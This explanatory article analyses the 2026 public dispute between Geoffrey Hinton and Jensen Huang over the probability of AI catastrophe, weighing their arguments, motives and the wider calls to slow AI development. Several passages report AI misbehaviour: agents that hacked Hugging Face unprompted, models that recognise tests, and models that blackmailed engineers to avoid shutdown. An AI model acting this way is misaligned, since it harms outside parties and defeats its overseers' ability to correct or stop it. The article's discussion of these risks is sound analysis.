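# Geoffrey Hinton's September 2026 reply to Jensen Huang on the risk from AI

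## Who are Hinton and Huang, and what set off their dispute?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research underlies modern artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang heads Nvidia, the company whose chips train and run most of the world's leading AI models. In September and October 2026 they disagreed in public about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, which can mean human extinction, an AI takeover or harm on a mass scale. Huang told the American broadcaster CBS that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030. Hinton told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the risk of catastrophe was 10–20% and that AI development should slow down. A wider argument about the speed of AI development had begun two weeks earlier with a resignation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

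### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton comes from England, has spent much of his career in the United States and Canada, and is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. Journalists often call him "the godfather of AI" for his work on neural networks, the type of program behind nearly all current AI. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers train the network by feeding it examples, measuring the error in its output, working out which way to change each weight to reduce that error, and repeating this a very large number of times. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues helped popularise backpropagation, which is still the standard way of working out those changes. Because the weights come from training and no designer chose them, the people who build a network often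 cannot tell by inspecting it how it will behave in a new situation, and this is where much of the present worry about AI starts.

Many researchers doubted the approach until 2012, when Hinton and two graduate students built a network that could identify objects in photographs. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later became chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Google paid $44 million for the company Hinton had started around this technology, and he then worked at Google for ten years, according to Paolo Confino's 2024 profile in Fortune. Hinton shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics with the American scientist John Hopfield for their work on neural networks.

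Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He has warned about them ever since, though he has never described AI as only harmful. In *The Godfather in Conversation*, a University of Toronto interview from the early period of his warnings, he described both the danger of losing control of AI and its large benefits for medicine and for dealing with climate change, and said that "nobody really knows what's going to happen". He also complained that far more people were working on improving AI than on keeping it under control.

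Hinton's public position on what to do about the risk from AI has changed. In the spring of 2023 more than 1,100 prominent people in technology signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton, who already considered AI an existential risk, called such a pause "utterly unrealistic". By the autumn of 2025 he had signed a much stronger statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks. A summary on NDTV's *Geoffrey Hinton* page describes it as a call to ban artificial general intelligence until global safety measures exist, although the statement itself used the word superintelligence. Hinton may still doubt that governments would impose such a ban, but he has become more willing to ask for one.

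*The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Hinton was still saying the new "beings" would soon be much smarter than people. A South Korean report, NewsTomato's *젠슨 황, 노벨상 석학 힌턴에 “AI종말론 그만하라…무책임”* (2026), adds that Hinton had recently briefed members of the US Congress behind closed doors. It also says he had repeatedly put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, so the number he gave NDTV was not new.

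### Jensen Huang

Huang, an electrical engineer, co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and is its president and chief executive. The company first made graphics chips for video games. A graphics chip carries out many simple calculations at the same time, because a screen has many points to colour at once, and training a neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic. Hinton and his students trained their 2012 network on two Nvidia gaming cards, and the success of Hinton's method then created the demand that made Huang's company rich.

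The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), a Bloomberg story, describes Nvidia as the world's most valuable company and the top beneficiary of the data centre boom. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after several heads of AI companies had called for slower progress, as investors worried that spending would slow too. Huang therefore has a large commercial interest in how fast AI progresses. That interest is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it is not evidence that they are false.

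He also has unusual access to the US president, Donald Trump. In June, Huang said that Trump "calls me in the middle of the night" (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*).

### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. Only a few companies build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

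An *AI agent* is a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Older chatbots answer a question and stop, whereas an agent starts from a user's goal, runs a command or opens a web page, reads the result, and chooses the next step, repeating this for hours if necessary. Agents are fairly new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were not powerful enough to act coherently in the world. He says two things changed his mind about speed, one of which was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to.

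*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The definition covers only ability, but Hinton tends to attach a prediction about motives. Fortune (2025) reports that he expects a superintelligent AI to have a strong desire to survive and to gain more control. He may be right, but that prediction needs its own argument, since a person could accept that superintelligence is coming and still reject the prediction.

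*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which the system obeys someone who uses it to do harm. The Associated Press drew roughly this distinction in a report of 14 September, which The New Indian Express published as *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). It sorted doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving superintelligence ends up controlling people and those where a rogue state or other malicious users turn AI against everyone else. Loss of control also differs from extinction, since people might regain control after a week, with some harm done, or lose it permanently and survive.

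### The mood of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Self-improvement here means that AI systems build their more capable successors. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

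Coxon's allegation was narrower than many of those viewers may have supposed. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considered the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure of competition, but he did not claim it was fake. He said researchers can see the hazards and carry on because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop this kind of AI.

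Both the press and Huang called Coxon a whistleblower, though he does not quite fit the usual sense of someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing. Coxon told Madison Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He also said that the models now know when someone is testing them and will think about it, which makes them harder to monitor. But his post mainly reported what his colleagues believe.

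It deserves some weight as testimony about those beliefs. Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, and employees' shares don't begin to vest until six, so he had no equity in the company and nothing to gain from inflating its importance. He still holds equity in OpenAI. He was a researcher in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. The Associated Press wrote of two former Anthropic "safety researchers" who had gone public that week. If Coxon was one of them, the description was imprecise, since his job was to make the models more capable.

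Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was correct. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Hubinger's personal estimate was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment ...". His estimate is one person's judgement and cannot be checked against past cases, but it shows that fear of extinction extended beyond retired professors and departing employees to a senior researcher who was still doing his job.

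Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published his essay calling for a deliberate slowdown in how fast frontier models become more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it. Altman wrote that "pacing" does not mean stopping, but that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Hinton joined the call almost at once. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reported on 14 September that Hinton considered the risk of losing control of AI significant and thought experts were guessing at the odds.

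Critics opposed Amodei's plan for different reasons. Trump and Huang rejected the alarm itself, while others accepted that the race between companies was dangerous but distrusted the people now offering to slow it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could make the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doubted that the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. The dispute between Hinton and Huang therefore covers only part of the wider argument.

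### The sequence of events

- 12 September 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 14 September: Trump telephones Huang on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and calls the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax".
- 18–20 September: CBS News releases an interview in which Huang puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.
- 22 September: News outlets report Hinton's interview with NDTV.
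- 23 September: *The New York Times* releases an episode of *The Ezra Klein Show* in which Huang calls Hinton's predictions irresponsible.
- 13 October: Hinton answers Huang in *The Guardian*.

Amodei's essay carries only the month, but The Straits Times dates it to 12 September. That agrees with Stanciuc (2026), who in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* places the president's call two days after the essay. The CBS interview came out over a weekend. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* has a picture dated Friday 18 September and belongs to the network's Sunday programme, but Dina (2026) had already written about Huang's 0% figure on the Saturday, in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. For NDTV, the firm date comes from a syndicated summary, CINA Radio's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* (2026), which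 appeared on 22 September and reported that Hinton had in effect called Huang a profiteer.

Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown less than a week before Huang spoke to CBS, and Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* presents the interview as a rejection of those calls. Hinton then responded on NDTV to Huang's figure of zero. The Klein episode appeared a day later, but Huang may not have heard the NDTV interview before recording it, since podcasts are usually recorded some time before release. According to NewsTomato, he attacked an estimate of about 10% for the collapse of society, which it describes as a figure that Hinton had been giving for some time.

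The October interview leaves less room for doubt. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* (2026) covered it on 13 October, mainly for what Hinton said about the president. Three days later, Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) described it as an answer to Huang's attack on Hinton's predictions, and also reported that Hinton had joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

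## What did Hinton tell NDTV?

Speaking to NDTV, Hinton called for a slowdown, put the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%, and suggested that Huang speaks as someone who profits from AI. He also agreed with Amodei and warned that Huang "has Trump's ears", meaning the president listens to him.

NDTV's syndicated summary, which CINA Radio carried on 22 September, consists of a headline and two sentences. Only the headline, "You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet", is in quotation marks. The two sentences are NDTV's rather loose paraphrase. NDTV writes that Hinton "has warned of serious and potentially fatal consequences" if nobody checks AI development in time. "Fatal" could refer to one death or to everyone's, and "checks" could mean anything from a new regulation to a ban. The word "profiteer" also comes from these sentences. NDTV introduces it with "essentially", so it is the broadcaster's description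 of Hinton's point and not a quotation from him.

### The call to slow down

Huang had asked for the opposite a few days before. He wanted companies to develop AI "as fast as we can", according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*. Prokerala's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026) reports that he attached a condition, that companies should not release systems that are unsafe or not ready. Hinton would presumably accept that condition. They disagree about whether checking each product before release is enough, or whether the speed of development is itself dangerous because the checks cannot keep up.

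Hinton asked for a slowdown in AI development rather than a halt. NDTV reported that when an interviewer asked him in 2025 whether he would stop AI development altogether if he could, he said he didn't know, because "it's not like nuclear weapons, which are only good for bad things". Someone who expects large benefits from AI in medicine has a reason to prefer a slowdown, since a halt would give up those benefits.

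Hinton takes a harsher view of superintelligence, which he had said earlier in September 2026 would be foolish to build. That fits a little awkwardly with asking only for a slowdown. A slowdown would just postpone the mistake if building superintelligence is always a mistake, but it makes sense if the mistake is building it before anyone knows how to control it, because it leaves more time to find out. The statement Hinton signed in 2025 supports the second reading, since it called for a ban only until certain safety conditions were in place. He also seems to think time is short. According to NewsTomato, his recent closed-door briefing to members of the US Congress concerned AI safeguards within the next year.

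### The 10–20% figure

NDTV's summary gives no period for Hinton's estimate and does not specify what "catastrophe" means, so the estimate cannot be compared with others. Hinton's earlier statements do not settle what he meant, because he has given the same range for different outcomes. NDTV reported it in December 2024 as the chance of human extinction within 30 years, and in April 2025 as the chance of AI taking over. AI could take over without killing anyone, so these are different predictions.

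It would also be a mistake to infer a period for Hinton's 10–20% from that month's news. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) named Hinton in its headline of 10 September, then asked whether AI could kill humans within a decade. The decade came from a researcher at Anthropic, and nothing ties it to Hinton's figure. Hinton's 2024 estimate covered 30 years.

Hinton appears to have given NDTV his usual range for a very bad outcome caused by AI, with no firm deadline. Huang's estimate of zero was for the end of the world by 2030, a narrower outcome with a much nearer date.

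The reply still has a point. A week earlier Hinton had described experts' estimates of the odds as guesses, presumably including his own. On that view, the problem with Huang's number is its certainty. Someone who says zero claims to have ruled the outcome out. That takes a much stronger argument than saying 10–20%, which admits uncertainty and can be revised up or down as evidence arrives. Hinton's figure alone cannot show that Huang lacks such an argument for the period up to 2030.

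### The suggestion that Huang profits

"Profiteer" is a stronger word than Hinton's point requires, because it ordinarily means someone who makes excessive gains, usually from other people's hardship. Huang plainly earns more if AI companies keep buying chips quickly, and that is enough reason for Hinton to advise listeners to be careful.

Huang had questioned motives first. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports his charge that AI leaders who scare the public must have hidden reasons, which Prokerala lists as political, commercial or attention-seeking. By 22 September, each side was attributing the other's opinion to what the other stood to gain.

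Such explanations have some use, because a claim is weak evidence if the person making it would say the same thing whether or not it was true. As Nvidia's chief executive, Huang would probably reject a slowdown even if the risk were substantial, so his rejection should not reassure anyone much. Discounting his view completely leaves a listener with no reason to think the risk is zero, but it doesn't give them a new reason to think it is 10%.

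If views are discounted for commercial interest, the discount also applies to people Hinton agrees with. Amodei has such an interest too, as Karpf pointed out, although a chief executive who asks for slower progress seems at first to be speaking against it. The charge fits Hinton less well, because he gave up his job at Google to speak freely. But Huang's list of motives also includes the wish for attention, which a retired professor could have as easily as anyone.

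### Amodei and Trump

Hinton agrees with Amodei, although critics of AI companies have often disagreed with the people who run them. He still agreed in November, when he told Channel 4 News that he was pleased Anthropic was warning about the dangers of its own technology, as Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. Agreeing that a slowdown is needed does not commit him to every detail of Amodei's plan, or to trusting Anthropic to carry it out.

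The remark about "Trump's ears" explains why Hinton thought a chipmaker's opinion worth answering. Huang's optimism could affect more than his own company and perhaps its investors, because a president who shares it can refuse to regulate. Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026) had also described Huang in July as influential with the Trump administration, in an interview where Huang urged Washington not to let "science fiction" about AI shape policy. Eight days before the NDTV report, in the telephone call at the All-In Summit, Trump had dismissed efforts to slow AI as politically motivated or a Chinese scheme, according to The Straits Times.

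Access to someone is easier to observe than influence over them, though. Trump might have opposed a slowdown even if he had never spoken to Huang.

### The tiger cub comparison

Hinton had been comparing AI to a tiger cub since at least spring 2025. In an interview broadcast on 26 April, he told CBS (2025) that "we are like somebody who has this really cute tiger cub", and that such a person should worry unless they can be very sure the cub won't want to kill them when it grows up, as TechSpot reported. He used the comparison again that July in a conversation with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, which Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) summarises.

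The reasoning is that a cub is too weak to do its owner serious harm, but it will grow until the owner can no longer restrain it. The owner cannot tell from the cub's behaviour what it will want by then, and if it turns out to want something harmful, it will be too late to act. So the owner has to deal with the risk while the animal is still small.

The tiger cub comparison supports only the conclusion that the owner should worry. Hinton puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to keep the cub, because even a modest chance of being killed makes keeping it a bad idea. He doesn't need to show that an attack is likely, so the comparison is compatible with a 10–20% chance of catastrophe. Hinton introduced it to CBS as the best way to understand the situation "emotionally", which is a fair description because the comparison makes the risk vivid but doesn't establish how likely it is.

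The tiger comparison has several weaknesses as an account of AI. People know that grown tigers are dangerous because they have seen many of them, but nobody has seen a superintelligence. Part of the alarm the comparison causes comes from knowledge about tigers that has no equivalent for AI. A superintelligence could be gentler or more dangerous than a tiger.

A tiger also inherits its instincts from ancestors that survived by killing prey, and raising a cub kindly does not remove those instincts. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, which its makers choose and can repeat if they dislike the result. Hinton's proposed remedy depends on this difference. Fortune reports that he wants developers to give AI models something like a "maternal instinct", because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he can cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Nobody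 can give a tiger a maternal instinct towards its owner. If developers could give one to an AI, the comparison would no longer apply, and if they cannot, training gives them less control than the objection requires. Hinton evidently thinks it is possible but that nobody has done it yet.

Engineers can also test an AI model in ways that an owner can't test a tiger cub. Before releasing a model, they can copy it, put the copies in thousands of invented situations and record what they do. The cub's owner has only one animal and can't check in advance how it will behave as an adult. Tests of AI models have already found some bad behaviour. In the conversation with Thompson, Hinton cited models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, according to Digital Watch. One can read this as evidence that testing works, since people found the problem, or as evidence that the models are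 dangerous.

But testing today's models does not show how the far more capable AI that Hinton fears will behave, especially if it can recognise a test and act accordingly, as Coxon said current models already do. Engineers also learn a good deal from the reasoning that models write out in ordinary language, but Hinton doubts that this will last. In remarks that NDTV reported in January 2026, he said he would not be surprised if AI systems developed their own language for thinking, "and we have no idea what they're thinking". If that happened, engineers could only observe how the systems behave.

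Another objection came from India two days after the NDTV report. A tiger can bite without anyone's help, but the expert interviewed in *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026) argued that people have to make "a long set of decisions" before AI can affect the real world. Someone has to connect the system to a power grid or a laboratory, and people can refuse to do so. This is a good answer to the idea that a program could destroy the world just by thinking. It is weaker against AI agents, because companies build them so that people don't have to approve each step, and every connection that makes an agent more useful removes one of those decisions. The attack on Hugging Face is an example. It also shows a way the comparison understates the risk, since a tiger cub is supposed to be harmless at this stage.

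The tiger analogy doesn't fully fit the call for a slowdown, because an owner can't make a tiger grow more slowly, while AI models become more capable only because companies spend money on making them so. People therefore have more control over AI's growth than over a tiger's. Slowing AI down would still help only if someone used the extra time to find out what goals the more capable models will have.

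### What was new in the interview

Little of what Hinton told NDTV about the danger was new. He had compared AI to a tiger cub at least 17 months earlier, and the 10–20% range was even older. He had also complained about profit before, and in January 2026 NDTV reported his prediction that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". His support for a slowdown was more recent, but it had already been public for eight days.

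Hinton's reply to Huang was new, particularly the link he drew between Huang's commercial position and his access to the president. IBTimes UK's *Geoffrey Hinton Says Trump Knows 'Almost Nothing' About AI* (2026) reports that Hinton went further three weeks later, criticising Trump directly for opposing government safeguards and saying that he knows "almost nothing" about AI. The two complaints are related because a president who knows little about a technology depends more on the people who explain it to him.

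## Why does Huang say there is no chance of disaster by 2030?

Huang gave CBS a number but didn't explain how he calculated it. Most of his surrounding remarks were about how companies should build AI and who should hold them to account. His case is better than the number alone suggests, but only some of his reasons concern how likely a catastrophe is. The others explain why he wants companies to develop AI quickly.

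### What he told CBS

According to Hong, Huang said there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be "the end of the world." He accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate but called the public warnings irresponsible and unscientific. He did not claim that AI would do no serious harm before 2030 or that it would be safe afterwards.

Huang thinks of safety as a problem for engineers. He had explained this at more length on 15 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. According to *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, he said AI is complicated but is still a computing system, which people built and can therefore manage. He also said companies don't have to choose between speed and safety, because they can work as fast as possible and still hold back any product they aren't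 sure about.

That is the background to his remark on CBS that "we should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Hinton also thinks AI development should go no faster than it should, so the remark's meaning depends on who decides how fast that is. In Huang's view, the company judges whether its product is ready, and customers and courts punish it if it judges badly. Stanciuc (2026), in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, reports that Amodei raised a difficulty with leaving this to companies earlier in the same session. He imagined a carmaker that believes it has the best safety record when a rival's car has an accident, and he wanted AI companies to look at their own records.

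Huang probably wants companies to work at full speed normally, but to pause or pace their work if they feel out of control. He gave that advice about pausing at Dreamforce, only three days before CBS published his call for speed. Dina's headline dates the advice to August, and Dina reads the CBS interview as a reversal of it.

Huang told the Dreamforce audience, "We don't need any new laws." Ingham (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*, summarises his position as a belief that market forces can manage the risks. Huang also told CBS that the people calling for new rules were "actually not asking for more laws" but "to be relieved of the laws we do have".

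The accusation makes most sense as a point about competition law, which generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce. An agreement among AI companies to slow down comes close to that. By late September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were facing an antitrust lawsuit over such an agreement, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026). Companies that want to slow down together would therefore benefit from an exemption from that law. Huang may have meant this, although he did not name a law in the remarks that Hong quotes.

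The first half of the accusation is wrong about Amodei. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted government intervention to reduce the risks to the public. He called for significant federal regulation again in an essay on 30 November. He was plainly asking for new laws, though he might also want an exemption from an old one.

### How his position developed

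Huang was once more open to new rules. In 2023 he said at an event in Stockholm that legal norms for AI "have to be developed", according to Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia chief urges laws, standards for safe AI*. Nvidia later announced, in Finkle's *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*, that it backed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by the Biden administration.

Huang was already arguing in a 2023 interview with Goldman Sachs that AI should be developed as fast as possible "because safety requires technology" (quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Huang Urges Faster AI Development*). His example was the car, which is much safer today than it was generations ago because it contains more technology.

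In December 2025, Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that an AI takeover was "extremely unlikely" (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*). When an interviewer asked him about Elon Musk's estimate of a 20% chance that AI could destroy humanity, Huang gave no direct answer, according to TechSpot.

Huang made his fullest argument in May 2026, when the television presenter Becky Quick interviewed him at the Milken Institute, an American think tank. In the institute's transcript, *Leading in the Age of AI*, he compares AI with an aeroplane. Engineers make aeroplanes safe with several kinds of sensor and with backup systems that take over when the main ones fail. AI models have guardrails, which stop them from doing certain things, and companies repair a guardrail each time someone gets past it. Quick objected that an aeroplane can't decide to fly itself into the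 ground. Huang replied that guardrails had improved a great deal in two years, which does not quite answer her objection.

Quick then told Huang that Hinton put the chance of AI ending human existence at 20–30%, and asked whether Hinton was completely wrong or had only got the percentage wrong. Her figure is higher than the range Hinton gave NDTV. Huang replied that Hinton was wrong to overlook how many capable people were working to prevent this. He said that ten times as many people work on keeping AI safe and useful as on making it smarter. His answer suggests that there is a risk to prevent, and he did not say that the chance was zero.

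Huang was blunter by July. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), he called both the idea that AI will end humanity and the forecast that it will destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". He gave the 0% figure in September.

Huang went from "extremely unlikely" to zero within ten months, and his published remarks contain no new finding that would explain the change. One innocent explanation is that the statements cover different periods. He gave Rogan no date, and a person can reasonably be more certain about the next few years than about the whole future.

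### What he concedes

Huang conceded more than one would expect from someone who puts the risk at 0%. When Quick asked how to make AI safe, Huang began by saying that there was "a lot of technology yet to invent". He also thought countries should agree not to deploy AI against each other, as they have with chemical and nuclear weapons. Yet in the same interview he denied that AI is a weapon, telling the audience that they all needed AI but "none of you should have a nuke".

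He also answered "absolutely" when Quick asked whether there was a role for government regulation. He wanted regulators to treat AI in medical scanners as they treat other medical instruments, and he was surprised that a self-driving car didn't need a licence. This is hard to reconcile with his statement four months later that no new laws were needed. Perhaps he distinguishes between the uses of AI, which existing regulators cover, and the models themselves, which he would leave to the companies. Even under that distinction, a licence for self-driving cars would need a new rule in many places.

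Earlier in 2026, Huang granted that people with gloomy views of AI say "a lot of very sensible things", as reported in PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'*. In his September interview with Ezra Klein, he said that if AI companies really could not contain their experiments, the answer would be to shut them down. Huang and Hinton therefore agree that some level of danger would justify stopping, but disagree about whether there is any sign of that danger.

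### Fear as the greater danger

Huang told the Milken audience he was most concerned that "science fiction stories" would make Americans too frightened to use AI. He argued that the United States gained from the last industrial revolution because it applied the new technology, regardless of who had invented it. A country could therefore lead in building AI and still fall behind countries whose people were more willing to use it.

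Huang had been saying similar things all year. In March he said that "warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). Around the start of May he said that people who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help but that their predictions will backfire (Ma, 2026). In June he recommended that everybody use AI (Fortune, 2026).

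Huang may well be right about the effects of fear. If a hospital refuses a tool that finds tumours because its patients have heard that AI will kill everyone, some of those patients will be worse off. But the harm a warning causes is no reason to think the warning is false.

Huang's ranking of slow adoption as a greater danger than extinction also depends on extinction being very unlikely, so it can't be used to show that extinction is unlikely. Besides, businesses and hospitals could adopt the models that exist now while companies took longer to build more capable frontier models. Fear might slow both adoption and development, but a deliberate slowdown need only affect development.

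### Do his reasons support a figure of zero?

Huang's claim about the number of people working on safety, if true, supports a low probability of disaster. Hinton has complained that far more people work on improving AI than on controlling it, but the two men are probably counting different people. Huang included those who stop a model from "hallucinating", or stating false things as fact, and those who get it to produce useful work. That group could include nearly everyone who improves a commercial product. Hinton is concerned with people who study how to keep control of something more intelligent than they are. His count is more relevant to a claim about the end of the world, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for superintelligence suggests that much of the work on control remains to be done.

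The aeroplane comparison supports Huang's case better. Suppose an AI system has three safeguards and each fails one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail only one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Redundancy makes flying safe in roughly this way, and it could make AI safe too.

But the calculation is only right if the safeguards fail independently. Unlike a broken fuel pump, an AI model could be working to get past the safeguards, and it might beat all three with the same trick. The chance of total failure would then be closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. Whether AI models will ever do this is a large part of Hinton and Huang's disagreement, so the comparison can't settle it.

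Aviation also became safe partly through accidents. Huang accepts this for AI, and told Quick that companies have to try products out in the marketplace because no engineer can think of every malfunction. This works for failures that people survive and can repair, but it protects against a failure that kills everyone only if smaller failures come first and people act on them. Smaller failures may well come first, since the attack on Hugging Face did limited harm and helped persuade Amodei to ask for a slowdown. By Huang's own method, his request looks like at least a reasonable response to an accident.

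The attack also falls outside his rule that companies should hold back products that aren't ready, because the harm came from OpenAI's testing of its agents' hacking abilities, not from a product released too early. His remark to Klein about shutting down companies that can't contain their experiments does cover such a case, but it is a much stricter rule than anything he told CBS.

Huang answered people who find AI mysterious by asking, "If we don't know how it's built, how do we keep making it better?" But people can improve things they don't understand. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Similarly, the engineers who train neural networks can measure an improvement without being able to explain it. Huang also says that AI is not alive or conscious. He may be right, but an AI agent doesn't have to be either to break into a computer system.

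Existing law makes ordinary accidents less likely because a company that harms people can lose a great deal of money in court, which gives it a real reason to be careful. The law protects much less well against enormous accidents, since a company can't lose more than everything it has, its owners pay nothing for damage beyond that, and nobody could sue if everyone were dead. TechCrunch's writer objected more simply, in the report that Сизов carries, that even well-meaning companies ship faulty software with consequences they did not foresee.

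Faster development could also make AI safer, but only if each year's progress improves the safeguards more than it increases the dangers. Cars don't show that this will happen with AI, because they became safer over a century in which no car became able to do much beyond driving. If some of the technology for making AI safe still has to be invented, as Huang said in May, his confidence about 2030 also assumes that it will be invented in time or that AI won't be dangerous enough by then to need it.

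The second assumption is easier to defend, and it relies more on the date than on any of Huang's reasons. In September 2026, the start of 2030 was a little over three years away. To kill everyone by then, AI would have to become far more capable, gain the physical means and overcome whatever people did to stop it. Someone could think this very unlikely without trusting guardrails at all.

Huang's "0%" is best taken as an emphatic way of saying that the chance is too small to plan around. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the old probability by a number that reflects how strongly the new evidence favours the claim. Zero multiplied by any number is zero, so someone who really put the chance at zero could never raise it, whatever happened. But Huang has described circumstances in which he would close the companies down, so presumably evidence could change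 his mind.

That makes the figure more reasonable but less informative. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand risk corresponds to an average of eight million deaths and a one-in-a-million risk to 8,000, though both might seem too small to worry about in daily life. A government would want to know which Huang meant. Dina points out that the AI companies publish risk estimates and thresholds for dangerous capabilities rather than using zero.

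### Who stands to gain

Huang told CBS that the talk of doom, given who was voicing it, "makes no sense to me, so they must be doing it for ulterior ...". This inference assumes that the warnings are unfounded, because people would need no ulterior reason to give well-founded ones. The accusation about motives therefore depends on Huang's view of the risk and can't be used to support that view.

Huang has also attributed different motives to people who warn about AI. In January he suggested that rivals who wanted heavy regulation were acting out of self-interest (Çelebi, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams “doomsday” AI narratives*). In May he credited people who give warnings with "good intentions". In July he said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage". On 10 September he told a Goldman Sachs conference that the industry was talking up cybersecurity because it was about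 to launch products, and asked "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Axios, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). On CBS he said he didn't know what the motives were. Different companies could have different motives, but his accusation is difficult to test because it changes so often.

Huang has a large financial interest in AI. Nvidia reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the three months to late October 2025, and about 90% of it ($51.2 billion) came from the data centre business that sells its AI chips. The company reached a valuation of $5 trillion that year, according to PC Gamer. At the Milken Institute, Quick told Huang that a proposed wealth tax in California could cost him personally about $8 billion.

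A slowdown might cost Nvidia less than these figures suggest. Huang told Quick that an AI agent needs about a thousand times as much computation as an older chatbot, and that the number of users was growing. Much of the demand he described comes from running models, so it could continue even if companies took longer to build new ones. The fall in Nvidia's shares after the calls for slower progress was also fairly small.

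Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic and has also invested in both. If their leaders' warnings worked as advertising, Nvidia would share in the profit. Huang is criticising his own customers when he attacks those warnings, which would be surprising if the simplest version of Hinton's charge were true.

Amodei's interest became more visible when Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026, about six weeks after he published his essay on slowing down. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the filing leaves public shareholders with almost no control. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge weakens the idea that he is acting for money but doesn't rule it out, because Huang put Anthropic's value at nearly a trillion dollars in May, and a fifth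 of a founder's stake in a company that size is still a fortune. The founders can also give away the equity without losing their votes, so they keep their influence over the future of AI, which is valuable too.

Amodei could gain or lose from slower progress. It could protect Anthropic's lead and burden its competitors, but it could also delay the better models that Anthropic hopes to sell. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that the company's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei shared his essay calling for federal regulation. The timing is consistent with the view that he profits from such calls, but share prices rise for many reasons, and one day's rise can't show that the essay pleased investors.

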